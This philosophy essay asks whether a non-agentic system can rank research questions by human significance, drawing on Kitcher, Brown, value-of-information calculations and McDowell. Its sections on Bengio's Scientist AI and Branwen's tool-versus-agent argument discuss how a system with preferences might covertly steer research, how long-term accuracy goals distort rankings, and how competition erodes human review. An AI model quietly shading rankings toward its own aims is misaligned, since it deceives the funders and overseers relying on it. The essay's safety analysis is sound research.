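# Can a system rank research questions by human significance without interests of its own?

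## What makes a research question significant, and to whom

Research priority-setting is the choice of which questions to investigate when there isn't enough money, equipment or time for all of them. A doctoral student does it when picking a thesis topic, a funding agency when ranking proposals, and a government when dividing a budget between cancer research and cosmology. Each needs a standard of significance, a way to judge which questions are more worth answering. AI systems can now propose research questions in bulk and rank them, so they need one too. People seem to base theirs on their needs and curiosity. Whether a machine can rank by that standard without needs or wants of its own depends partly on where significance comes from, an older problem in the philosophy of science.

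### Why truth is not enough

Truth alone is not enough to rank research questions, because there are far too many truths. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, notes that there are infinitely many truths about the contents and arrangement of his office over time. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, imagines a research programme to establish how often the letter "e" occurs in a university library. Even if its methods were impeccable and its answer correct, the programme would not be worth funding.

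Much of the recent discussion starts from Philip Kitcher's book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), which compares science with map-making. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out most of the streets, but it is more useful to passengers than a topographic map that shows the hills more accurately. Kitcher thinks that no body of science could serve every purpose, just as no atlas could, because which truths are significant depends on a particular group of people, with their practical interests and their history. Longino (2002), in *Science and the Common Good*, identifies this rejection of any single standard as his main departure from his earlier views.

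If significance could be measured without reference to interests, a system could compute it much as it computes a distance. Magnus works through the obvious candidates for such a measure, and each has problems. One is that a truth is significant to the extent that it helps people discover further truths. A truth that helps someone catalogue trivia passes this test, so the further truths must themselves be significant, which starts a regress. Another is that more truths count for more, but most lines of inquiry could lead to infinitely many truths, and nobody can weigh these infinities against each other without already having ranked the truths in them. A weaker claim is that a body of truths is more significant than any smaller body it wholly contains. This is reasonable, but rival theories almost never contain one another in this way, and someone who thinks significance depends on interests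 can accept the claim too.

Kitcher questions grander aims: discovering the laws of nature, giving a unified account of the world, and identifying the fundamental causal processes. He asks what would be so valuable about achieving each one. He considers objective explanation the most promising candidate, but what counts as an explanation depends on the question. For example, an account of selection pressure helps explain why the numbers of male and female births follow the trend they do, but an account of the underlying chemistry does not.

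The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout hold that truths about the structure of the world have value in themselves, so physicists had good reason to look for the Higgs boson regardless of what the search led to. Magnus replies that they give no argument for this. An interest-free measure of significance may still exist, but since the candidates so far have failed, the burden of proof is on those who want one.

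### Kitcher's account

Kitcher allows two ultimate sources of significance. One is practical, since some questions bear on people's desire to be healthy, fed and housed. The other is epistemic, meaning that the answer is worth having for its own sake. Kitcher traces this to what he calls natural curiosity. People simply want to know what the past was like or how living things grow. Magnus gives the example of a child looking up at the jaws of a fossil *Tyrannosaurus*, with no thought of mineral exploration.

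Everything else in science gets its significance from these sources. Kitcher shows this with a significance graph, in which arrows link questions, claims, techniques and practical goals. Before bacteriologists found the microbe that causes syphilis, for example, doctors studied how the disease varied with climate and season. They cared about this because it might be a clue to the cause, and they cared about the cause because they wanted a treatment. Once they had the microbe, the arrows to the climate question disappeared and it stopped mattering, although its answer was still true.

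A graph of this sort shows that a question matters and why. Magnus points out that it does not show how much the question matters or combine the interests of people who care about different things. Kitcher addresses this with well-ordered science, the research agenda that an ideal discussion would choose. In this discussion, people begin with their own preferences, learn about everyone else's, and agree on a list of concerns. Experts then report which projects could address those concerns, giving their best estimates where they are unsure, and the participants vote on an agenda. After the research, the participants decide how to apply and share the results.

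Kitcher (2013) restates his view in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*. He requires that scientists first tutor the participants to correct identifiable factual errors, and that the participants represent all points of view, including those of people in countries too poor to fund research and of people not yet born. He insists that there is "no outside source of value" behind their decision. Curiosity can still count, because the participants might find a purely theoretical question so interesting to so many people that they rank it above a practical one, but they have to be willing to make that comparison.

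This discussion is meant to define a target. Nobody has to hold it, and Kitcher thinks it would be absurd to try. In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) use this target to criticise how the world spends money on medical research. They defend a fair-share principle, under which research funds for about equally tractable diseases should be proportional to the suffering each causes. In the figures they cite, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis together made up 21 percent of the global disease burden but received 0.31 percent of public and private funds for health research. In 2001 the world spent about $102 on diabetes research for each year of healthy life lost to diabetes, and about $6 on malaria research for each year lost to malaria.

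### Two weak points: curiosity and the unknown verdict

Brown accepts that significance depends on context but complains that Kitcher leaves out too much of it. His first objection concerns curiosity. Kitcher dismissed the search for laws or causes by asking what would be so valuable about it, and Brown asks the same about the things people are supposedly curious about by nature. If the only answer is that people who do not share the curiosity are dull, a defender of laws can say the same. Curiosity also varies between people. Salvador Luria, a Nobel laureate in microbiology, admitted to little enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe or the early Earth. Brown also argues that a mild curiosity counts for very little beside pressing needs, so Kitcher's account will "radically underestimate the significance of many projects in science".

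He then argues that connections on a graph are neither sufficient nor necessary for significance. Descartes' evil demon, who might be deceiving everyone about everything, has connections to every field of inquiry, yet no working scientist worries about him. Chaos theory, computer science and climatology attracted intense interest in their early days even though they had only weak links to earlier science. A question from a new field is unlike those people have already judged, and a system that only traces links to established concerns would tend to score it too low.

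Brown's replacement comes from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. On this view, inquiry starts when something interrupts a practice and the people engaged in it do not know how to go on, as when a doctor prescribes the usual antibiotic and the patient fails to improve. A problem's significance depends on how important the practice is and how badly the problem disrupts it. A small uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines can be crucial because vaccination is so important. A fundamental disruption in high-energy physics can be significant even to someone who considers the field fairly unimportant.

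This works better for new fields, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to comparing practices. Someone still has to decide how important vaccination is compared with particle physics, and Brown says only that practices come to matter through a complex history. He adds that whoever makes the assessment must know the practice and have "some sort of sympathetic connection" with the practitioners and the way they experience the disruption.

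Magnus is friendlier to curiosity. He thinks it is a real source of significance, and that without it science would aim only at practical power. But he worries about its effect on Kitcher's ideal discussion. A participant who eats bananas but has never heard of banana blight will recognise it as a problem once a farmer explains it, because the information brings out a practical concern she already had. Her curiosity is much less stable. Teachers know that what students become curious about can depend on the order in which the material is presented, whether the class comes before or after lunch, and whether the room has windows. Kitcher doesn't specify such details for the ideal discussion, so there is no determinate fact about what its participants would end up curious about. The discussion therefore yields no precise agenda for basic research, and cannot settle, for example, how much to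 spend on space exploration rather than particle physics.

Magnus does not regard this as a fatal problem. People can recognise that an arrangement is badly ordered without knowing the best one, and the malaria figures are an example. The problem is more awkward for a ranking system, because basic research is where people would most like help. If the interests themselves don't settle the order of basic questions, a perfect model of those interests won't either, so a machine that still produces a complete ranking has drawn part of it from something else.

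Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that even if the ideal discussion had a definite result, nobody could know it. He compares the discussion with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which imaginary parties choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society. Rawls gave them the same basic goals and a short list of options, and philosophers still dispute whether he worked out their choice correctly. Kitcher's participants differ in every way people differ and have to settle an entire research budget. Even the fair-share principle does not follow from the set-up. The participants might prefer to favour diseases of the worst-off, or to spend equally on hard and easy diseases because getting a hard one is bad luck. No single measure of suffering will rank medicine against education or cosmology.

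Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and denies that Kitcher's arguments justify using the ideal. That seems too strong here, where the ideal serves only as a clear example of a standard that rests on human interests. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that one can often recognize an improvement without a picture of perfection. A system that compares two questions at a time may therefore avoid some of the difficulty, but it would still need a way to handle pairs that human interests don't rank.

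### What changes when a machine does the ranking

Human rankers have always had interests, so philosophers had little reason to ask whether a ranker needs them. Kitcher's definition of well-ordered science seems to allow a ranker without any. Science is well-ordered when its actual agenda matches the ideal one, however people bring the match about. Magnus suggests in a footnote that a benevolent central office might do this best, and if an office would qualify, it is hard to see why a computer program would not.

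The question matters in practice because some researchers want to build AI without interests of its own, for safety reasons. Such a non-agentic system, like Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, may be highly intelligent but has no goals of its own and little or no means of acting in the world. A system that preferred some outcomes to others might steer research towards them by quietly moving some questions up a list. If ranking requires no such preferences, a non-agentic system could help people choose what to study. Otherwise, either people would have to rank the questions themselves or developers would have to put preferences back into the system.

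One of three answers to consider, the computation answer, is that ranking needs only a calculation over modelled interests, which represent what other people want or wish to know. This representation is an input, like a table of rainfall, and does not motivate the system to do anything. Kitcher's definition favours this answer because it defines the right agenda by its content, regardless of who finds it. Magnus's argument is the main problem for this answer so far, because calculation alone cannot settle the order where the inputs leave it open.

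According to the commitment answer, ranking also needs a commitment to the standard, meaning a disposition to get the ranking right and to correct errors, without any preference about what the research leads to. A model of human interests will be wrong in places, and a system that is indifferent to this will return the wrong order without trying to correct it. Kitcher's imaginary participants have something like this disposition. In a passage that Larroulet Philippi quotes, Kitcher describes them as "dedicated to promoting the wishes other participants eventually form". They are an imperfect example, because they also have wishes of their own.

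According to the stake answer, a system can rank questions only if it has a stake in the outcome, meaning a preference about how the world turns out that can move its choices. Having interests of one's own here means having such a stake. Brown comes closest to supporting this answer. He thinks that inquiry begins with a doubt somebody really has, and that an assessor needs sympathy with the people who have it. But such sympathy may fall well short of a stake. A historian can understand exactly why a failed experiment distressed an alchemist without wanting any gold. Brown's condition shows that a list of stated preferences is not enough input, but it doesn't show that a richer model of people's troubles would also be insufficient.

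The choice between the answers matters for design, because a non-agentic system can do the ranking if the computation answer is right but not if the stake answer is. It is less clear whether such a system could do it under the commitment answer, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a standing disposition to be accurate is already a goal.

### Predicting a verdict and applying a standard

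A system can seem good at ranking research by significance when it is really estimating citations. For example, a paper might make a small refinement to a fashionable technique and come out early, with convenient software. Over the next five years, hundreds of authors might mention it in their introductions because everybody else does. Without it, nobody would be sicker or poorer, or understand anything less well. A system that estimates citations should rank this paper near the top, while one that ranks by what people need and want to know should put it near the bottom.

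Both systems would be right, because they have different tasks. The first predicts a verdict by estimating what people will say or do about a question. The second applies a standard by working out what it supports in the case, whether or not people will say so. In medical research, for example, a system that learned from the spending figures Reiss and Kitcher cite would correctly predict that malaria gets little money, but anyone who treated its output as a ranking by significance would repeat the neglect they criticize.

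Richardson, reviewing Kitcher's later book on science and democracy, notes that Kitcher refuses to leave the research agenda either to scientists alone or to majority rule by untutored citizens. By that standard, even if a system used surveys to predict perfectly how either group would vote, its predictions would not establish which questions are significant.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity went unrecognised until years after his death, but Magnus shows that it is not a simple example of a standard supporting research that people ignore. Participants in an ideal discussion in Mendel's day would have relied on the science of their time, so they would not have chosen his pea experiments either. They would have chosen well if given a graph of all the true connections, but then they would already have known what the research was meant to find out. A ranking can therefore apply the standard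 correctly to the available evidence and still miss something important, so missing one case like Mendel's does not show that a system is merely predicting verdicts.

A defender of the computation answer can reply that, on Kitcher's account, the right ranking is the verdict that ideal participants would reach, so applying the standard just is predicting what they would say. This is correct as far as it goes, but no such discussion has taken place, so a system has no record of one to learn from or check itself against. Its records are citations, grants and reviews, left by people who had careers to think about and had not been tutored in anyone else's needs. To get from those records to the ideal verdict, the system would have to identify which of the recorded verdicts were mistakes, and it cannot do that by predicting more of them.

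## Computing a ranking from someone else's interests

The best case for the computation answer comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a woman has to choose between several options and doesn't know which will turn out best. She can choose now, or she can first learn the answer to some question. The value of information is how much better she expects to do by learning the answer first. To calculate it, take her expected payoff if she chooses after hearing the answer, and subtract the best expected payoff she could get without it. In symbols:

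value of information = E[max<sub>a</sub> u(a, s)] − max<sub>a</sub> E[u(a, s)]

Here u(a, s) is the payoff of option a if the world is in state s, and E is the average over possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The payoffs are an input, so they can be anyone's.

### A worked example

A hospital has a known treatment worth 60, in whatever units measure what its patients want. A new treatment is worth either 100 or 0, with equal chance. Without a trial, the hospital should keep the known treatment, because the new one averages only 50. If a trial first reveals whether the new treatment works, the hospital gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80, so the answer is worth 80 − 60 = 20.

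Farmers can plant a new seed that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, or their usual seed, which pays 4. If they don't know how the new seed will do, they should plant it, for an average of 5. If they do know, they get 10 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 7. The answer is worth 7 − 5 = 2, so a program using the formula ranks the question about the treatment first.

The same program can also use the payoffs of a different population, whose illness is mild and whose survival depends on the harvest. If the payoffs for the treatments are a tenth as large as before and those for the seeds are ten times as large, the ranking reverses without any change to the program.

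| Question | Average without the answer | Average with the answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, original payoffs | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Seed, original payoffs | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Treatment, payoffs divided by ten | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Seed, payoffs multiplied by ten | 50 | 70 | 20 |

The program has no stake in the harvest. It can also account for studies that are sometimes wrong. A trial that gave the right result only 80 percent of the time would be worth 10 to the first hospital instead of 20, because a good result would raise the new treatment's average payoff only to 80.

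The ranking in this example depends on the scale of the treatment payoffs relative to the harvest payoffs, but nobody could tell from the hospital's choices which scale is right. Dividing all the treatment payoffs by ten wouldn't change what the hospital should do, which is to keep the known treatment if it has to guess and switch if the trial goes well. If the same people face both decisions, they can reveal the scale by saying, for example, how much of the harvest they would give up for better treatment. If the patients and the farmers are different people, somebody has to decide how much one group's payoffs count against the other's.

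### Questions that change no decision

The formula covers Kitcher's practical source of significance but leaves out curiosity, because it gives a question no value unless some answer to it would change what somebody does. A value of zero seems right for the number of times the letter "e" occurs in a library, and it fits how the question about syphilis and climate stopped mattering in Kitcher's example. But the formula also gives zero to the question of how *Tyrannosaurus* hunted, which many people would like answered even though they would do nothing differently afterwards.

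One repair is to add a payoff for knowing. If people would give up three units of harvest to learn how *Tyrannosaurus* hunted, the program can add three to the value of that question. The program still needs no curiosity of its own, but for this part of the value, the formula only returns the number somebody entered. If curiosity is as unstable as Magnus thinks, there may be no definite number to enter, and the program would have to leave some basic questions unranked rather than use a made-up number.

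Practical uses that nobody has thought of are also a problem. The calculation needs a list of options, so someone using it in Mendel's day to value research on heredity would have had to list plant-breeding methods that did not yet exist.

### Unknown payoffs

People rarely provide a table of payoffs, so a program can assign probabilities to several candidate payoff functions and average them. Suppose it gives the original payoffs above a probability of 0.7 and the rescaled ones 0.3. The treatment question is then worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 14.6, and the seed question 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4. The treatment question stays first as long as the probability of the original payoffs is above one half. A question that ranks high under every candidate will rank high whatever the probabilities are, but when the candidates produce different rankings, the result depends on the probabilities.

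Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we cannot get these probabilities from watching what people do alone. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out both the person's payoffs and her planner, which is whatever turns her wishes into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Any payoffs are consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

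The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. In a third, she wants to avoid doing exactly that and always makes the worst choice. Each needs a program barely longer than one that only describes her behaviour. A sensible explanation, in which she wants to be healthy but is forgetful and short-sighted, needs a longer program. It is also only about as simple as an explanation in which she has the opposite wishes and systematically fails to fulfil them. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and they admit that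 a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest.

The absurd explanations would make a ranking of research questions useless, because under each of them every question is worth zero. If a person wants nothing, no answer can benefit her. If she already does exactly what she wants, no answer can improve on it. If she wants to avoid whatever she does, she could do better by doing anything else, which takes no research.

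The twin with opposite wishes would value the answer equally. Someone who wanted the hospital's patients to do badly would choose the new treatment if she had to guess. On learning that it works, she would switch to the known one and gain 40. This happens half the time, so the answer is worth 20 to her. The twins' values always match when there are only two options, but they can differ with three or more. With two options, a program could therefore be completely wrong about which outcomes people want and still correctly calculate how much an answer is worth to them.

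Mistakes about the scale of payoffs are worse for a ranking, because they can reverse one that has to serve two groups, as the hospital and the farmers show. Armstrong and Mindermann set these mistakes aside as unproblematic, since multiplying all of one person's payoffs by ten doesn't change her preferences.

Their result explains the previous section's finding that a system cannot learn which past verdicts were mistakes by predicting more verdicts. For example, the low spending on malaria in Reiss and Kitcher's figures could mean that funders cared less about malaria than about other diseases, or that they cared equally and neglected it through ignorance or habit. We can't tell which from the spending alone. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so surveys help only if the program assumes that people mostly know what they want and report it sincerely.

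### Is a supplied assumption an interest?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that somebody has to supply normative assumptions, which are claims about people's payoffs or planners that nobody can deduce from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that a description of how things are does not by itself imply how they ought to be. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

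For a research ranker, one such assumption might be that a funder who would change her mind after seeing the disease figures was making a mistake before she saw them. Kitcher assumes something similar when he has scientists tutor the participants in his ideal discussion. A programmer could write either this assumption or its opposite into the program as a rule, and the program would run equally well. It would not defend the rule or try to influence funders, so by the definition used here it has no stake in the outcome.

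The assumption determines what counts as an error, which for a human ranker depends partly on her own concerns. A person also had to supply it, presumably someone who cared about getting malaria funded or at least about getting the answer right. Data about people are therefore not enough to compute a ranking, but a program may still be able to rank questions using a model of people's interests and the assumptions they supply for interpreting it.

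However, nobody can list in advance every way a funder might be mistaken, so a case will eventually arise that the supplied assumptions don't cover, and the program will have to extend them. Some philosophers think evaluative concepts follow no pattern an outsider could see, in which case no written list would be enough.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed design for a capable system without interests of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building it from two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and averages over the theories to compute the probability that the answer is correct. It keeps no memory between questions, so the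 same question always gets the same reply.

The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the available ways of acting in the world) and goal-directedness (the tendency to favour some outcomes over others). On this view, an AI system needs all three to pose the kind of danger Scientist AI is designed to avoid. Scientist AI is supposed to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

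Under their strict definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers give one class twice the weight of another. By that test, a ranker that gave double weight to a year of life lost in a poor country would have a preference, even if a public vote had set the weight. This is a much weaker condition than having a stake in the outcome, and it raises the question of where in the system to put such a weight.

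Bengio and colleagues propose a way to choose experiments without using weights. In their research cycle, the system forms competing theories from the data and looks for experiments that would tell them apart, then people run the experiments and add the results to the data. An experiment's information gain is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. Nobody can list every possible experiment, so they would train a generator to propose an experiment more often the higher its information gain. To train the generator efficiently, the system would repeatedly draw a candidate experiment, a relevant theory and an outcome expected if that theory were true. A second network would learn to estimate information gain from many such draws.

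Information gain does not measure significance. In the worked example, both questions have two equally likely answers, so answering either provides one bit and the questions tie, whatever the patients and farmers want. Finding out whether a coin under a library desk landed heads up also provides one bit. The method can help someone choose good experiments once they have decided which theories are worth telling apart, but a ranking by significance is supposed to help with that decision.

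Scientist AI could still make the predictions for such a ranking, estimating how likely the new treatment is to succeed and how many patients would recover if it did. A short program could then apply the formula to these estimates and people's payoffs. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes a similar division of labour. He compares the system to the laws of physics, which have no preferences about the state of the world, and to a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments, although people could later use the system's predictions to plan them. When someone in the audience asked about human values, he replied that deciding what is right and wrong should be a social choice.

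In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design further. Several of them work at LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build such systems. They call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Its training compares its answers with a fixed body of data and never rewards it for what happens when people use those answers.

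They also state a formal condition for this. If two futures can't be distinguished using the past or the system's starting assumptions, swapping them wherever they occur in the questions should not change the predictor's answers. A predictor that shaded its estimates to favour one of these futures would violate the condition. They offer it as a specification because it would be hard to test a finished system for it from outside.

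The design treats most text as a record of what people have said. For example, it treats the sentence "Red is the best color" as the fact that a certain person said so. It would presumably treat a claim that malaria research matters more than diabetes research the same way. The predictor could then estimate how many people would agree with the claim, but that would only predict their judgments. A user who wanted it to apply a standard would have to include the standard in a question with a true or false answer, such as whether malaria research receives less money than it would if funding were proportional to suffering.

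Weights and payoffs can go in what Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, code around the predictor that uses criteria people can read and audit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and a separate layer compares the estimates with safety thresholds people have already set. A research ranker could use people's payoffs in the same way. The double weight for poor countries would then be a visible number outside the predictor, and the public could change it without retraining the predictor.

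Publishing a ranking can also make it true. If a program announces that a field will be productive, money and students may follow, and the field may become productive. A different announcement might have done the same for a rival field. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scaffold use written criteria to choose between such self-confirming predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) offers a deterministic rule that leaves only the choice of a lattice, a kind of mathematical ordering. In both approaches, people have to supply something that the predictions do not determine, either the criteria or the lattice.

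The 2026 paper's safety theorem gives a ranker limited protection. It sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. That limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the limit is low because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training never directly rewards. But honest mistakes, which the theorem does not cover, could skew a ranking without any coordination. For example, they could push malaria down the list if the data contain little about diseases of the poor.

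All of this is still a design. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the inference methods only on fairly short theories in particular domains. The 2026 paper states requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm.

### From rating moves to playing them

Some critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is as clear as the design requires. Suppose someone trains a classifier to rate chess moves, then connects it to a robot that always plays the top-rated move. The result is a chess player, although the classifier hasn't changed. Whether the classifier counts as an agent seems to depend on what people do with its output. Likewise, a program that ranks research questions becomes a funding agency if a bank automatically pays for work on the top-ranked questions.

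This is right about the combined system. Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. But it doesn't follow that the classifier had a stake in winning. One test would be to connect it to a robot that always plays the lowest-rated move. If the classifier had a stake in winning and knew about the robot, it would give the best moves the lowest ratings. An ordinary classifier would rate the moves as before and lose. Similarly, a ranker without a stake would give a funder the same list whether they followed it, ignored it or did the opposite.

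The reply depends on how developers train the system. If they reward the classifier for winning the games that follow from its ratings, its ratings will adapt to the perverse robot. A research ranker could develop a similar tendency if its developers retrained it each year to produce lists that funders adopt. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of feedback in their 2026 design, though they allow later training runs to include observed consequences as ordinary data.

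The chess example supports the view that a system can compute a ranking from someone else's interests. The classifier was already good at rating moves before anyone connected it to a board, and its standard came from the people who decided what a good move was.

### Choosing what to examine

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a more serious objection. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. Branwen replies that even scoring requires choices about which data to look at, how long to compute and what new information to collect, and that a system that learns to make these choices well will outperform one that doesn't.

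The gains can be large. In a toy problem that Branwen cites, a learner that chooses its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, instead of on the order of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. He also cites AlphaGo, which reached professional level at Go by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

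A research ranker cannot avoid such choices, because nobody can give it a complete list of questions. Suppose it has rough estimates for a thousand questions and time to study fifty carefully. A question it skips is unlikely to reach the top of the list, so its choice of fifty already influences what people investigate.

The program can, however, use the value of information to decide which questions to study further. If the leading question is worth about 20, a question worth 2, give or take 1, needs no further study, because no plausible result would bring it to the top. A question worth 18, give or take 10, probably does need it. The payoffs in this calculation are still those of the people the ranking is for, less a deduction for the computing used. Deciding what to study also takes time, so at some point the program has to follow a fixed rule that people have given it.

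Bengio and colleagues give a similar reply in the 2026 paper. They say that a part of the system that learns which database to search should count as successful if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, whatever that answer leads people to do. The restriction to the current question is important because, as they warned in 2025, a system aiming at long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A ranker with that aim could favour questions whose importance is easy to judge, because its later rankings would then look better.

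A system that directs its searches towards accuracy has something close to a commitment to the standard. Branwen's argument is therefore a good reason to move from the computation answer to the commitment answer, at least for rankers that have to find their own candidates. It is a weak reason to accept the stake answer as well. He points out that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose only to report its results. This shows that the ability to act can help, but a system can choose what to read without preferring that the trial succeed.

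*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system cannot work out what causes what from correlations alone, so it must either act or rely on causal assumptions. A commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science. This objection matters less for a ranker, which can use the results of experiments that people have run and can recommend a new one without running it.

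Branwen also expects competition to push people out of the process. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. In medical research, the check is usually a small part of the total time. If a trial takes three years and a committee takes a month to approve it, removing the committee saves less than 3 percent. The pressure to remove people would be much greater in fields where a program can run an experiment in minutes.

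Searching by expected value has another drawback in new fields. If a ranker studies only the candidates that already look promising, it will seldom examine questions like those in Brown's example of early chaos theory. Its developers could have it spend some time on randomly chosen questions, but they would have to decide how much, and the payoffs give little guidance in a field that nobody has yet learned to value.

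## Whether an outsider can carry a standard to new cases

To extend people's interests and assumptions correctly to a question they don't cover, a ranker has to apply them in what counts as the same way as before. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the best-known reason to think this is harder than it looks.

### Going on in the same way

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out the even numbers. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he was going on in the same way. His earlier numbers don't prove him wrong, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4".

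More examples wouldn't help, since some other deviant rule would always fit them too. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n, where n is the position. It also fits 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4). The added product is zero for the first four positions and 24 for the fifth, so the next number is 10 by the first formula and 34 by the second.

Past verdicts on research questions can fit several standards that disagree about a new question. Suppose people have always judged it significant to ask how to cure diseases, and somebody now asks how to slow normal ageing. The earlier verdicts fit both "whatever prevents bodily decline" and "whatever restores people to the health normal for their age", but only the first standard covers the new question.

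A whole community can be inclined to make a mistake in applying its own standard. If everybody who added a long column of figures made the same slip, the total would still be wrong. This is one reason to reject the view that the right verdict on a new case is whatever the community would be inclined to say, which would make predicting people's verdicts the same task as applying their standard. McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, explains that the philosopher John McDowell considers this view untenable and reads Wittgenstein as not holding it.

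Blomberg (2007) points out in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* that Wittgenstein's considerations about following rules concern language and meaning in general, so they raise no special problem for machines or outsiders. A calculator adds 2 correctly without any interest in numbers. An argument that outsiders have particular trouble with significance would need to be about evaluative concepts, which people use to call things good or bad in some way.

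### McDowell's argument

McDowell gives such an argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). The non-cognitivists he opposes think that someone who calls an act courageous notices a neutral feature of it, one that anybody could detect whatever they valued, and adds an attitude of approval. McDowell asks whether an observer could learn to detect this feature without even trying to understand why the community admires courage.

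Here is the argument with "significant question" in place of a moral term. The first four premises follow Blomberg's reconstruction, and the fifth is an addition needed to apply the argument to machines.

1. People can be right or wrong to call a question significant, even if nobody has judged that question before.
2. If calling a question significant were only a matter of noticing a neutral feature and adding an attitude, people would be right only when the question had that feature.
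3. If all significant questions shared a neutral feature, an observer could learn to recognise it and so pick out significant questions in new cases, without trying to understand why anyone cares about them.
4. No such observer could do this, because significant questions share no neutral feature.
5. A system without a stake in the outcome is such an observer.

McDowell can conclude from the first four premises that the non-cognitivists are wrong. The last two premises imply the stake answer's claim that a system without a stake in the outcome can't pick out significant questions in new cases.

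The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that there is no shared neutral feature. Philosophers call this shapelessness. Blomberg's version requires only that at least one evaluative concept be shapeless, so someone still has to show that significance is. Most of the literature is about "thick" concepts such as cruelty, which describe and evaluate at once, whereas significance seems closer to a "thin" concept like goodness, which describes very little. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that this difference doesn't matter, because McDowell was making a point about evaluation in general and never drew the distinction.

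Shapelessness is consistent with the claim that two questions alike in every neutral respect, including their circumstances, must be equally significant. McDowell argues that this doesn't guarantee a pattern. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts about a question settle whether it is significant, which gives 2<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of answers, slightly more than a million. If only two of the facts mattered, a learner could find that out from a few dozen verdicts. But if each combination had its own verdict, unrelated to the verdicts on similar combinations, a thousand verdicts would cover less than a tenth of one percent of the combinations and wouldn't help the learner predict the rest.

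Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* defends McDowell with cases where a neutral description fits but the evaluative word doesn't. A man who slaps crying babies so that he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but he isn't courageous. Some pieces of rotting flesh are small, pale and fragile, as many delicate things are, but we wouldn't call them delicate. Requiring an "appropriate amount" of some further quality doesn't help the non-cognitivist, since judging what is appropriate is itself an evaluation.

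Describing significance neutrally is similarly hard. "An unanswered question about something millions of people use" includes the question of how long the average shoelace sold last year was. If we also require that the answer change what people do, the description still includes the question of which false rumour would start a bank run fastest. Requiring a change for the better would exclude that question, but the description would no longer be neutral.

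These examples show only that some descriptions fail, and the last one suggests one that might work. "For the better" could become "in ways the people affected would prefer if they knew the facts". Someone can make this claim about other people's preferences without sharing them. McDowell's observer can't use it, because he makes no attempt to understand what people care about. A system with modelled interests has information about what people care about, so the fifth premise, which treats the system as McDowell's observer, is already doubtful.

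### Hare and the hidden pattern

A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson reject the first premise, at least for moral terms. They think there is no right or wrong in such judgments, only attitudes and attempts to change them. If this were true of significance, a ranker could predict verdicts but would have no standard to apply. That is hard to accept, because people correct themselves about what is worth studying, for example when they learn how little money malaria gets.

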